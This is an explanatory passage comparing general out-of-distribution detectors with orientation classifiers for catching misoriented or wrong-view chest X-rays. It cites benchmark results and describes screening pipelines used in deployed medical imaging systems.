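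If the scores for correctly oriented and misoriented images are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 78% means that a threshold with false alarms on 5% of correctly oriented images catches about 29% of misoriented ones. In a set of 100,000 images with 100 misoriented, the detector would find about 29 of the 100 and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms. The orientation classifier would find almost all of them, with a few hundred false alarms at most. It can also identify which way an image is turned, so that software can turn it back. Nobody seems to have tested both on the same radiographs, but the choice of test images can't easily explain such a large difference.

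A rotation classifier must assign every image one of four orientations, even if the image is not a chest X-ray. *CheXmask* (2024), which outlines organs in public chest X-rays, found side views labelled as frontal ones and an X-ray of a mobile phone. The classifier would have to give the phone an orientation, possibly with high confidence. Woodland and colleagues defend general detectors by arguing that curators cannot list every fault in advance. Their detector did well on some faults it had not been trained on, with AUROCs of 98% for edge-filtered radiographs and 90% for images with black and white exchanged. But it reached only about 62% on images with no anatomy, partly because the network could reproduce a completely black picture.

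Other tests use images with the wrong view instead of the wrong orientation. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divided OOD inputs into unrelated images, incorrectly prepared images and unfamiliar diseases. For a model trained on frontal chest X-rays, the incorrectly prepared images included side views and images of children. Many detectors handled the unrelated and incorrectly prepared images adequately, but none was reliably better than chance at detecting unfamiliar diseases in chest X-rays.

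More recently, *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) combined a generative adversarial network with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to separate side views from frontal ones with 97.5% accuracy. These results probably overstate how well the same methods would detect flips, because a side view shows different shapes and overlaps, while a flipped frontal view contains the same ones in new positions.

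In the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, the best method on average was a simple classifier trained on the diagnostic network's features, with some OOD images as examples. For the incorrectly prepared chest images, they trained it with one kind of fault and tested it on the others. This is fairer than testing on the same fault, but the classifier still had an advantage over a detector trained only on normal images.

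Developers often deal with known faults before running a general detector. *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* (2023) describes a system with one module that checks for a conventional chest X-ray with normal black and white, and another that looks for the lungs. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (2026), the researchers removed scans sliced in the wrong direction before they tested OOD detectors on a deployed model. An orientation classifier would fit at this stage, leaving the general detector to handle only the faults that nobody thought to check for.
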